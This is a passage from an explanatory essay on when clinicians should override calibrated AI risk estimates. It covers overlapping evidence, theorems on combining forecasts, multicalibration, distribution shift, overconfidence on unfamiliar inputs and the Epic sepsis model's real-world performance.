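A person may also know that one of the model's inputs is wrong, which removes evidence instead of adding any. Suppose the AI's 10% estimate of illness depended entirely on a blood result, and the clinician discovers that the sample came from someone else. In a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, the estimate should go back to 20%. "Healthy" is still the better answer, but the odds against illness have fallen from 9:1 to 4:1, so further evidence now needs a likelihood ratio above 4, instead of 9, to justify saying "ill".

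A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how wrong inputs affected real decisions. The county used a similar 1-to-20 score to help hotline workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score shown was sometimes too low or too high. Workers could still look up the correct records themselves.

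De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest they were right, since more than half of the underestimated cases they sent on led to services for the family, against 15% of the others. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except in the highest band. The data don't show that they knew about the fault. They may have judged each case from the call and the records, which would have been enough to reveal that something was wrong with the score.

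Sometimes general knowledge is enough to override the AI. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01. Anyone who saw those prices could have rejected them without knowing what the algorithms had got wrong.

In less obvious cases, people often can't tell whether what they know is private. Holstein and colleagues report that hotline workers were unsure which information their model had. A worker might treat a fact as new when the score already includes it, or ignore a new fact, assuming the score includes it.

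### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, provide a mathematical model of this problem. They treat everything that could be known about a case as a large set of separate cues, some of which the person has and some of which the AI has. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

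λ = cues that both have ÷ all the AI's cues.

If the AI uses ten cues and the clinician already knows four of them, the overlap is 0.4. In the bedside sign example, it is 1 because she knows everything in the record.

One of their examples shows how much the overlap can matter. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. A flag from either raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If their evidence is independent, two flags raise it to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, so that one never appears without the other, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the AI's agreement for independent confirmation would then put the chance at about 83%.

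Double counting can also lead a clinician to abandon a correct override, as it could in the example of the bedside sign.

Amin and colleagues work out what happens when people always make this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. They measure each party's evidence by its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors, so that every extra cue adds the same amount. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence, and τ_A that of the AI's. The person's expected squared error after seeing the AI's advice is

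1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the error she would have if the two sets of evidence were separate. The second is the error added by their overlap. Without the AI, her error would be 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Comparing these quantities and the error of the AI alone gives three patterns. The table shows one example of each, with τ₀ = τ_H = 1.

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
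| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | Never | AI has up to 1.55 times the person's evidence | Above 1.55 times |
| 67% | AI has less than 0.68 times the person's evidence | 0.68 to 1.10 times | Above 1.10 times |
| 85% | AI has less evidence than the person | Never | AI has more evidence than the person |

A weak AI helps when the overlap is below one half, because it supplies more new information than old, and does harm when the overlap is above one half. At 85% overlap, for example, advice from an AI with half as much evidence as the person raises her expected error from 0.50 to 0.54. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never be worse off for seeing the advice.

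All three patterns end with the AI deciding alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, because each improvement gives the AI more cues while the person keeps double counting the cues they share. If people learned to separate what is new in the AI's advice from what they already knew, this would happen later, and if they used the advice perfectly, it would never happen.

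In all three patterns, the AI alone does best only when it has more evidence than the person. But the model allows for cues that the AI cannot reach, such as some bedside observations. If all the cues it can reach amount to less evidence than the person already has, no improvement in the AI will take it past that threshold. Whether the AI alone can do best therefore depends partly on how much evidence it cannot reach. The framework is theoretical, so it cannot settle this, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work.

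### When the model can read the notes

The information an AI can't access changes with the technology. Amin and colleagues expect overlap to stay roughly stable when a better model draws on the same sources, but not when it gains new kinds of input or new sensors. Recht notes that Meehl's formulas could only use machine-readable data, and in 1986 Meehl still remarked that computers could barely recognise printed characters. Language models can now process detailed health records. The Colorado algorithm did not use the content of the phone call because of where the county stored its text, but a model with access to that text could take the allegation into account.

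In the running case, suppose the clinician records the bedside sign in her notes and a new version of the AI reads them. It can now divide the 1,000 patients as she did, giving the 100 with the sign a 60% chance of illness and the other 900 a 4.4% chance. She and the AI now agree about the patients with the sign. For those without it, the AI's confidence in "healthy" has risen from 90% to 95.6%, so a new private fact would need a likelihood ratio above 21.5 to overturn the AI's judgment, up from 9.

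Even then, the AI depends on someone to notice the sign and write it down. Recht points out that Meehl's formulas needed this too, since a clinician might have to observe a patient's behaviour or facial expression before it could be recorded. Until someone records the observation, it remains private, and the clinician should go by her 60%.

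## Can a less confident human be right when both are calibrated?

In the bedside example, the clinician knew everything the AI knew and one thing more, so her estimate was better informed. More often, each notices something the other misses. Both can then be perfectly calibrated, and in the cases where the clinician puts the chance of illness at 60% and the AI puts it at 10%, the less confident clinician can still be right every time or wrong every time.

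### Thirty-two patients

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) gives a method for constructing such cases. With the two numbers from the running case, the method produces a clinic of 32 patients in three groups.

| Group | Patients | Clinician's estimate | AI's estimate | Answer under the confidence-gap rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, all ill | 60% | 10% | "Healthy" (wrong) |
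| B | 2, all healthy | 60% | 0% | "Healthy" (right) |
| C | 27, all healthy | 0% | 10% | "Healthy" (right) |

The clinician can't tell group A from group B. Three of the five patients in those two groups are ill, so she is right to give each a 60% chance of illness. The AI can't tell A from C, and 3 of the 30 patients in those groups are ill, so it is right to give each a 10% chance. The clinician recognises the patients in C as healthy, and the AI recognises those in B as healthy.

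The disagreement of 60% against 10% occurs only in group A, where all three patients are ill. The confidence-gap rule follows the AI there and misses all three. The clinician gets 30 of the 32 patients right, while the AI and the rule each get 29.

The AI's 10% is an average over 30 patients. The clinician would give only three of them a 60% chance of illness, and for those three the average is badly wrong.

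In the first 32 patients, the rule only matched the weaker party. If we add 32 patients with the roles swapped, so that the AI gives the 60% and the clinician the 10%, both are still calibrated over all 64, and each gets 59 right. The rule gets 58 right, fewer than either alone.

A hospital that noticed this might decide to side with whoever says 60%, but the same method can produce a case where that policy fails too. Take 47 patients, of whom 18 are healthy and 29 are ill. The clinician can't tell 27 of the ill patients from the 18 healthy ones, so she gives all 45 a 60% chance of being ill, which matches the 27 in 45 who are. The AI can't tell the other 2 ill patients from the same 18 healthy ones, so it gives those 20 a 10% chance, which matches the 2 in 20 who are ill. Only the 18 healthy patients receive both estimates, so the clinician is wrong about every one of them.

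Siding with the AI in this disagreement loses 3 patients in 32, while siding with the clinician loses 18 in 47. If a hospital has only the two confidence levels, the confidence-gap rule is the safer choice, but it can still be wrong.

### No fixed rule is safe

Peng and colleagues prove that the problem extends well beyond this rule. They define a collaboration strategy as any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes or no answer. One strategy is to follow the most confident party. Others are to take a majority vote, or to average the probabilities and answer "ill" if the result is above 50%.

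A strategy is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible population, which is a very weak requirement. A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same party's answer, except that it may depart from that answer when another party is completely certain, and may give either answer when the chosen party's own estimate is exactly 50%. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Any rule that uses both opinions beyond these exceptions will therefore be less accurate than either party in some population.

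The proof builds that population. If a rule doesn't simply follow one party, then for each party there is some combination of estimates where the rule contradicts it. The proof starts with a central group of patients who all receive one such combination and for whom the rule's answer is wrong. It then adds a group for each party, which that party can't tell apart from the central group but everyone else can. It sizes each added group so that the party's estimate equals the actual share of ill patients across that group and the central one. When the central patients are ill, a party whose estimate is *p* needs (1 − *p*)/*p* healthy patients for each of them. With three ill patients, a party that estimates 60% needs 2 healthy patients, and one that estimates 10% needs 27.

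In this population, no party is less accurate than the rule. A party that agreed with the rule about the central group is wrong there but right everywhere else. A party that the rule contradicted is right about the central group and wrong only about its own, smaller group, so it is strictly more accurate than the rule. The clinician, for example, was wrong about two patients and right about three. Repeating the construction for every party and merging the populations makes the rule less accurate than all of them, as in the clinic of 64.

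The argument does not apply when the AI is completely certain. If a calibrated AI gives a group of patients a 0% chance of illness, none of them is ill, so nothing the clinician adds can identify an ill one. The argument still applies at 1%. With estimates of 60% and 1%, the recipe gives groups of 3, 2 and 297, and the AI is 99% confident and wrong about all three ill patients. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other step in only to correct obvious errors. That requires calibrated certainty, which the participants in the GPT-4o fact-checking experiment did not have.

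The theorem applies to rules that involve no chance and are judged by how often their yes-or-no answers are right. Tossing a coin to decide whom to follow gives, on average, an accuracy halfway between the two, so it never does worse than the less accurate one. Averaging the two probabilities, which gives 35% in the running case, also never does worse than the worse of the two if the measure is squared error. Neither method helps much with the decision itself, because a clinician who consults an AI hopes to do better than either of them would alone.

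### When higher confidence deserves less trust

In a 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the best decisions may not follow a monotone rule, even when the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own estimates rise with the true risk. Under a monotone rule, raising either estimate can never turn a "yes" into a "no". For example, a clinician who treats a patient when her estimate is 60% and the AI's is 30% would also treat one when the estimates are 70% and 40%. She would probably look for a rule like this if she worked with the same AI for years and hoped to learn how far to trust each level of its confidence.

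Their smallest construction has three levels of human confidence and three of AI confidence. With round numbers, it describes 600 patients, 100 for each of the six combinations that occur. The cells show how many of each 100 are ill.

| | AI: 30% | AI: 40% | AI: 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician: 10% | 10 | none seen | none seen |
| Clinician: 40% | 10 | 70 | none seen |
| Clinician: 50% | 70 | 10 | 70 |

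Averaging along any row or column confirms that both are calibrated. Among patients whom the clinician puts at 50%, when the AI's estimate is 30%, it is 70% confident that the patient is healthy, but it is right about only 30 in 100. When its estimate is 40%, it is 60% confident and right about 90 in 100. For these patients, she should therefore trust the AI's prediction when it is 60% confident and reject it when it is 70% confident.

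The best possible rule for this table gets 480 of the 600 patients right. The best orderly rule gets 400, the same as the AI alone. A clinician who reasoned sensibly from the two confidence levels would therefore gain nothing from her own knowledge, even though the best use of it would get 80 more patients right.

A more accurate AI would not necessarily solve this. The result also holds when the AI's estimate is exactly the true chance of illness given everything in the record, because the clinician's estimate depends partly on information that is not in the record.

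### Human-alignment and multicalibration

What goes wrong in the table is that the share of ill patients sometimes falls when an estimate rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the absence of such reversals *human-alignment* (the term has no connection here with whether an AI shares human values). If *h* and *b* are the human's and the AI's probabilities of illness, perfect alignment means that

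P(ill | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(ill | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′.

The human and the AI are perfectly aligned if patients with higher estimates from both are at least as likely to be ill, even when the two disagree or differ in confidence. Some orderly rule is then the best possible rule, and small reversals of this pattern do limited harm. If all mistakes are equally serious and no reversal exceeds 2 percentage points, the paper's bound guarantees that some orderly rule comes within 5 percentage points of the best possible accuracy.

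Multicalibration, a stricter standard that requires calibration within many subgroups at once, can produce alignment. Here, the subgroups are the levels of human confidence. The hospital takes all the patients the clinician put at 50%, checks what share were ill at each value of the AI's estimate, and replaces the estimate with that share. In the table, an AI estimate of 30% becomes 70% for these patients, and 40% becomes 10%. For patients she put at 40%, the same two estimates become 10% and 70%. After this correction, answering "ill" whenever the AI's new estimate is above 50% gives all 480 of the available correct answers.

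The corrected number depends on the clinician's initial judgment, so she has to enter it before seeing the AI's. In the running case, the correction would replace the AI's 10% with the share of ill patients among those 40 whom she had put at 60%. If 26 of them were ill, the AI would show 65%, and the disagreement would be gone. Multicalibration restores an orderly rule because it includes a count of outcomes in groups like this one, which the confidence-gap rule skips.

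To see whether alignment matters with real people, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgments by 471 Americans on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes from census data. Participants gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's. On average, they moved towards "yes" as the AI's confidence in that answer rose, whatever they had thought at first, so they were using an orderly rule. The human and AI estimates came close to alignment only for cities, where there was a single reversal. Cities was also the only task where people with AI advice distinguished "yes" cases from "no" cases better than the AI alone did. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this result doesn't show that alignment was the reason.

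### The card game

An experiment could vary alignment while keeping the AI the same. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, recruited 703 people for an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They also stated their confidence that it was red, then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their guess. For each confidence value the AI could show, one pile had a higher share of red cards than that value and another had a lower share by the same amount, so the AI was calibrated by design.

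The researchers changed alignment by choosing which 21 cards people saw. One group saw a fair sample. A second saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number. A third saw a misleading sample that hid the difference, so if a pile was redder than the AI's number indicated, the visible cards tended to be blacker. As a result, among piles with the same AI number, this group tended to feel surer of red when red was less likely. The largest reversal was 6 percentage points with fair samples, 10 with exaggerated ones and 20 with misleading ones.

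When a participant's first guess was the less likely colour, people in the two better-aligned groups switched to the more likely colour more often than those with misleading samples, by at least 15 percentage points. When the first guess was the more likely colour, they kept it less often, by 1 or 2 points. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured a lower calibration error in the group with misleading samples (0.036) than in the other two (0.055 and 0.090), so ordinary calibration did not reveal the difference.

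The 15-point gap overstates the effect of alignment, because the groups saw different cards. Misleading samples moved people closer to the AI's number, so the AI contradicted them less often and had fewer chances to correct them. The best orderly rule would have scored almost the same in every group, so the limit proved in 2023 explains little of the gap.

A fourth group, which provided a cleaner test, saw the same misleading samples, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's number within four levels of human confidence, using the games of 302 of the recruits. The largest reversal fell from 20 points to 12. People ended on the better colour about 2 points more often, whether their first guess had been good or bad, though the evidence was weak for bad first guesses. The correction was rough, with only five AI values for each level of human confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez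 expect finer corrections based on more data to do better, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

### One cut-off for each level of human confidence

Alignment also reduces how much there is to learn. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove that under perfect alignment the best policy is a single cut-off on the AI's estimate for each level of human confidence. If the clinician thinks a patient has a 60% chance of being ill, "ill" is the better answer when the AI's estimate is above the cut-off for 60%. If that cut-off is 8%, she should override an AI that gives 10%, and if it is 20%, she should defer.

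Without alignment, the best decision must be learned separately for every combination of human and AI confidence. With four levels of human confidence and ten of AI confidence, that means learning 40 decisions instead of four cut-offs, one for each human level. Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total benefit lost over *T* decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With *H* human levels and *B* AI levels, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(*HBT*) for any learning method. Under perfect alignment, their method keeps regret to the order of √(*HT* log *T*). This bound doesn't depend on *B*, so an AI with finer gradations of confidence need not take longer to learn about.

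They tested learning algorithms on the records of the card game and the four earlier tasks, none of which was perfectly aligned. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs lost less than one that treated every combination separately in all four card-game groups and in every earlier task except the census one. The cut-off method needs only part of alignment, which is that the chance of a "yes" rises with the AI's number within each level of human confidence, and for census incomes it often didn't.

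The proof assumes that the decision-maker finds out the truth after every case, whatever she decided. This fits a doctor who starts antibiotics and gets the lab culture results a few days later, but not a bank, which never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

### Which records would rule out the worst case?

The theorem proves that there are populations in which a rule fails, but it doesn't show how common they are, and no real clinic is arranged to make a rule fail. Large reversals do occur in ordinary data, though. In the census task, people with one combination of estimates were 30 percentage points less likely to have a high income than people with another combination in which neither estimate was higher. A clinician who has only the two estimates can't tell which kind of population she is in.

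She could not learn this from better records about each party separately, either. For example, two hypothetical clinics, North and South, have 35 patients each. North has the original 32 patients and 3 more who are obviously ill.

| Clinician's estimate | AI's estimate | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10% | 3 ill | 2 healthy |
| 60% | 0% | 2 healthy | none |
| 60% | 100% | none | 3 ill |
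| 0% | 10% | 27 healthy | 25 healthy |
| 100% | 10% | none | 3 ill |
| 100% | 100% | 3 ill | none |
| 0% | 0% | none | 2 healthy |

Six patients are ill in each clinic. In both clinics, the clinician estimates a 60% chance of illness for five patients, 0% for 27 and 100% for three. The AI's estimates also have the same distribution in both. Each is calibrated and as accurate in North as in South, so auditing them separately would give the same results in both clinics. Yet when the clinician gives a patient 60% and the AI gives the same patient 10%, the clinician is always right in North and always wrong in South.

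Calibration leaves this much open because it is a weak requirement. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) explains that a single party's calibrated estimates can follow any distribution whose average is the base rate.

Economists have worked out how much each kind of extra knowledge would help. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) consider someone who must combine two calibrated forecasts without knowing where they came from. They measure how much larger her squared error can be than the error of someone who knows everything behind both forecasts. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) add the case where she also knows how often each forecaster gives each number. The table shows the best guarantee any method can give, to within 0.0001.

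| How the two parties' evidence is related | She sees only the two forecasts | She also knows how often each party gives each number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One party knows everything the other knows | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Independent given the outcome | 0.0225 | 0 |

Always answering 50%, whatever the two forecasts are, guarantees a squared error of 0.25. If she knows nothing about how the evidence is related, no method guarantees a lower error. The 0.25 figure comes from an example in which people have a disease exactly when two tests give different results. Each test alone leaves the chance at 50%, so both forecasts are 50% whether or not someone has the disease, even though the two results together would show who has it.

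When two calibrated parties disagree and one is known to have all of the other's evidence, that party's estimate is the one to use, even if it is less confident. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, the less informed expert gives 20%, which is 80% confidence in the opposite outcome, and the better informed expert gives 70%. The right answer is 70%, for the same reason that the clinician's 60% was right in the bedside example.

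Independence helps just as much, but assuming it is risky. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that combines a model's probabilities with a person's answers as if they were independent, and finds that it doesn't preserve the person's calibration. As the model approaches the best possible one, the assumption fails and the combined estimate becomes increasingly miscalibrated.

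When nobody can confirm either relationship, a hospital can still record the joint distribution of human estimates, AI estimates and outcomes. For each patient, it needs the clinician's estimate from before she saw the AI's, the AI's estimate, and whether the patient was in fact ill, including for patients it sent home. It can then look up everyone to whom the clinician gave 60% and the AI gave 10%. Extreme arrangements can be ruled out quickly, because one healthy patient with those estimates shows that the clinic isn't North, and one ill patient shows that it isn't South.

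It takes longer to find out whether the true share is above or below 50%. If 26 of 40 such patients were ill, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, so the data would only just support overriding. A clinician who gives 60% a few dozen times a year, and sees an AI estimate of 10% in only some of those cases, might need several years to collect 40. The hospital can speed this up by grouping similar estimates or pooling several clinicians, if it is willing to assume that those estimates or clinicians are alike.

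A system that assigns each patient to the clinician or the AI still has to ask the clinician for her estimate. Even with full knowledge of past outcomes, the best system that used only the record would get 62 of the 64 patients in the earlier clinic right, while a rule that used both estimates would get all 64. Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that to assign every case correctly, a system must be calibrated finely enough to distinguish the cases where the person is better from those where the AI is better. This is impossible if the person relies on information that the system never sees.

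## What happens to the AI's confidence when conditions change?

A hospital's count of how past disagreements turned out helps predict the next one only while the patients, the illness and the tests stay much the same. Calibration has the same limit because it is an average over a particular population. An AI that was calibrated in one hospital can be badly calibrated in another, or in the same hospital a year later, even if the AI hasn't changed.

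### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was built on and those it is now used on. *Shift Happens* (2021) sorts shifts by what has changed: the mix of cases, the base rate, or the link between a patient's features and the outcome.

A change in the mix of cases can ruin an AI's calibration even if each kind of patient is as likely to be ill as before. In the earlier example, the AI put 100 patients at 10%, and 8 of the 20 with a certain medical history were ill, but only 2 of the other 80. If the AI moves to a clinic where 60 of every 100 patients with that estimate have the history, about 25 of the 100 will be ill, but the AI will still put them all at 10%. Only a model that already made the best possible use of the record would avoid this problem. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial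 Intelligence”* describes an AI for diagnosing cataracts that was over 98% accurate in a pilot study and under 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals.

A change in the base rate means that a different proportion of patients are ill, though ill and healthy patients each look the same as before. The supplement gives the example of models for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, which did poorly at outside hospitals where pneumonia was more or less common.

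When the link between features and outcomes changes, the same features mean something different. Older blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer versions are more sensitive and can be positive in several other conditions, so a model built on the old test would overestimate the chance of a heart attack after a positive result. New software can cause the same problem. One model for predicting deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to a data system that recorded the same measurements slightly differently.

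### An outbreak

Suppose the AI in the running case was calibrated in a clinic where 5% of patients were ill. An outbreak has since raised that to 50%, but nobody has updated the AI, and it gives the next patient a 10% chance of illness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses an outbreak as an example of when a classifier's results should change with the base rate.

If the illness looks the same as before, the correction needs only the AI's number and the two base rates. The AI's odds were 1 to 9 and the old base-rate odds were 1 to 19, so the likelihood ratio of the patient's features is

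(1/9) ÷ (1/19) = 19/9 ≈ 2.1.

The new base-rate odds are 1 to 1, so

corrected odds of illness = 1 × 19/9 ≈ 2.1, which is a probability of about 68%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. In the earlier count for a clinic with a 5% base rate, the AI gave a 10% estimate to 20% of the ill patients and about 9.5% of the healthy ones. With the same shares, among 10,000 patients during the outbreak, the AI gives that estimate to 1,000 ill patients and 474 healthy ones, so 68% of the patients who get it are ill (1,000 out of 1,474).

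*Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (Davis, 2020) describes the general method, which is to work back from a model's output to what the evidence alone implied, then put in the new base rates, without retraining the model. The result depends heavily on the size of the outbreak.

| Share of patients now ill | What the AI's 10% should become |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 35% |
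| 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 68% |

A clinician who knows that half her patients are ill therefore has good reason to override the AI, even if she is only 60% confident herself. Her knowledge of the outbreak is unusual private information because it applies to every patient who comes in. If her 60% already allows for the outbreak and rests on evidence separate from the AI's, the combined chance of illness is 76%. But if she has only heard that there is "a lot of it about", and the true share is 20%, the AI's corrected estimate is still that the patient is probably healthy.

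The correction can also magnify small errors in the original estimate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that when the base rate changes, an error stays the same size in log-odds but may grow or shrink in probability. If the AI gave 10% before the outbreak when the true figure was 8%, it was wrong by 2 percentage points, and the corrected figure is wrong by nearly 6.

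The calculation's weakest assumption is that the illness looks the same. People who have heard about an outbreak may come in earlier, with milder symptoms, or with no symptoms. The ratio of 19 to 9 would then no longer hold, and the clinic would need new data to find the new ratio.

### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

One might hope that an AI would at least become less confident when a case is unlike anything in its training data. Often it doesn't, and a model with a single input shows why. Imagine that a model has learned from temperatures between 36 and 41 °C that

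log-odds of illness = temperature − 39.

Suppose a logistic regression model estimates a patient's chance of illness from body temperature in Celsius. It gives 12% at 37 °C and 88% at 41 °C. If a nurse enters 98.6, a normal temperature in Fahrenheit, the log-odds are 59.6, so the model gives a healthy patient a nearly 100% chance of illness. Its training data included no values near 98.6, but the formula keeps raising the log-odds by the same amount for each degree.

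Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, approach 100% confidence as inputs move far from the training data in almost any direction. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its score for each category is a linear function of the input. If you multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and the network's last step converts that gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard way to recalibrate a network, doesn't prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit.

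The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness is limited, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten categories of animals and vehicles, then showed it pictures that belonged to none of them. Its confidence averaged 80% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise, compared with 95% on ordinary test photographs. Training the network to be unsure about noise lowered those figures to 26% and 10%. But on photographs of other everyday things, which look much more like the training pictures, average confidence stayed at 76%. The fix worked on obviously strange inputs, which are the ones a person would be least likely to need help with.

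Changing a network's design can prevent the runaway confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that it is enough to add a suitably built extra category, which outweighs the others as inputs get further from the training data.

An AI's confidence also becomes less reliable on inputs that are only somewhat unfamiliar. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared the main methods for estimating confidence, using images with 16 types of distortion at five strengths, along with text and advertising data. With every method, calibration worsened as the data shifted further from the training data. Recalibrating on familiar data helped with small shifts but much less with large ones, and on shifted advertising data the recalibrated model did worse than the same model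 without recalibration. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks usually worked best, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

These networks are small and old, but newer models have a milder version of the same problem. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, all since superseded. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. In one test, they were given a person's sex and current age, and had to guess the age at which the person would die and estimate the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They put their chance of being within one year at 34%, when it was actually under 10%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on this test than ordinary chat models. The test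 made the task harder rather than less familiar, and the models' confidence fell by less than their accuracy. A change in conditions that makes cases harder would have the same effect.

Studies that change the type of question find that calibration carries over only in part. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to state their confidence on mathematics problems, then tested them on science and general knowledge. Its method had lower calibration error than the best rival method on two of those tests, but errors remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on questions in some languages and tested them in others. The average calibration error was 8 percentage points, compared with 14 for the models' raw word probabilities. However, one version of the method that was well calibrated on familiar questions did worse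 than the raw probabilities on a new set of mathematics problems. For image models, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method had lower calibration error than most rival methods at every level of distortion, so better training helps.

According to *CaliDist* (2026), irrelevant text in a prompt can distract a language model and change its answer without a matching drop in its confidence. A long patient record contains plenty of such text.

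### A sepsis model in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, sold hundreds of American hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of it every 15 minutes. Its fact sheet listed an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

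*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 and poor calibration. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight patients it flagged had sepsis.

A different mix of patients doesn't explain the whole gap. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but used billing codes to define the onset of sepsis differently. The mix of patients did matter in a later comparison of hospitals, which the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises. The model did worse where sepsis was more common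 and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations explain some of this, because they left sicker patients in the wards. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, which cancellations alone can't explain. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital switched the alerts off three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient.

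In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues attribute the false alarms to a changed link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Their explanation is plausible, and one of them chaired the committee that made the decision. But Wong and colleagues counted alerts without measuring how many were correct, so their figures can't confirm it.

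In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had tuned it. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version. Because every site had tuned the model, the study can't separate the benefit of tuning from that of a better design.

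Even after tuning, the same score meant different things in different health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alert at 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. The model also performed poorly on incomplete records. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, and between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases began during that time, depending on the site.

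Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn that the model's score is not a probability, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. They found no decline in the model's performance during the study, but the study lasted less than six months and included no disruption like the start of a pandemic.

### What each party can notice

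Finlayson and colleagues divide the work of spotting shifts between clinicians and the committees that oversee a hospital's AI. Their checklist, sorted by the three kinds of shift, comes to roughly this:

| What has changed | What a clinician may notice | What monitoring may notice | Usual repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mix of cases | Patients unlike those she usually sees | Records unlike the training data | Test on the new group, then retrain if necessary |
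| Base rate | News of an outbreak, or many similar cases | A change in how often the AI gives high scores | Recalibrate |
| Link between features and outcome | Alerts that don't fit the patients, or a new test or treatment | Little, until diagnoses come in or unless staff report new equipment or software | Retrain or switch off |

Clinicians miss some of the changes that can affect a model. One model for detecting hip fractures depended heavily on which scanner had taken the X-ray. A radiologist looking at the same image would have no reason to worry about a new scanner, though the person who installed it might.

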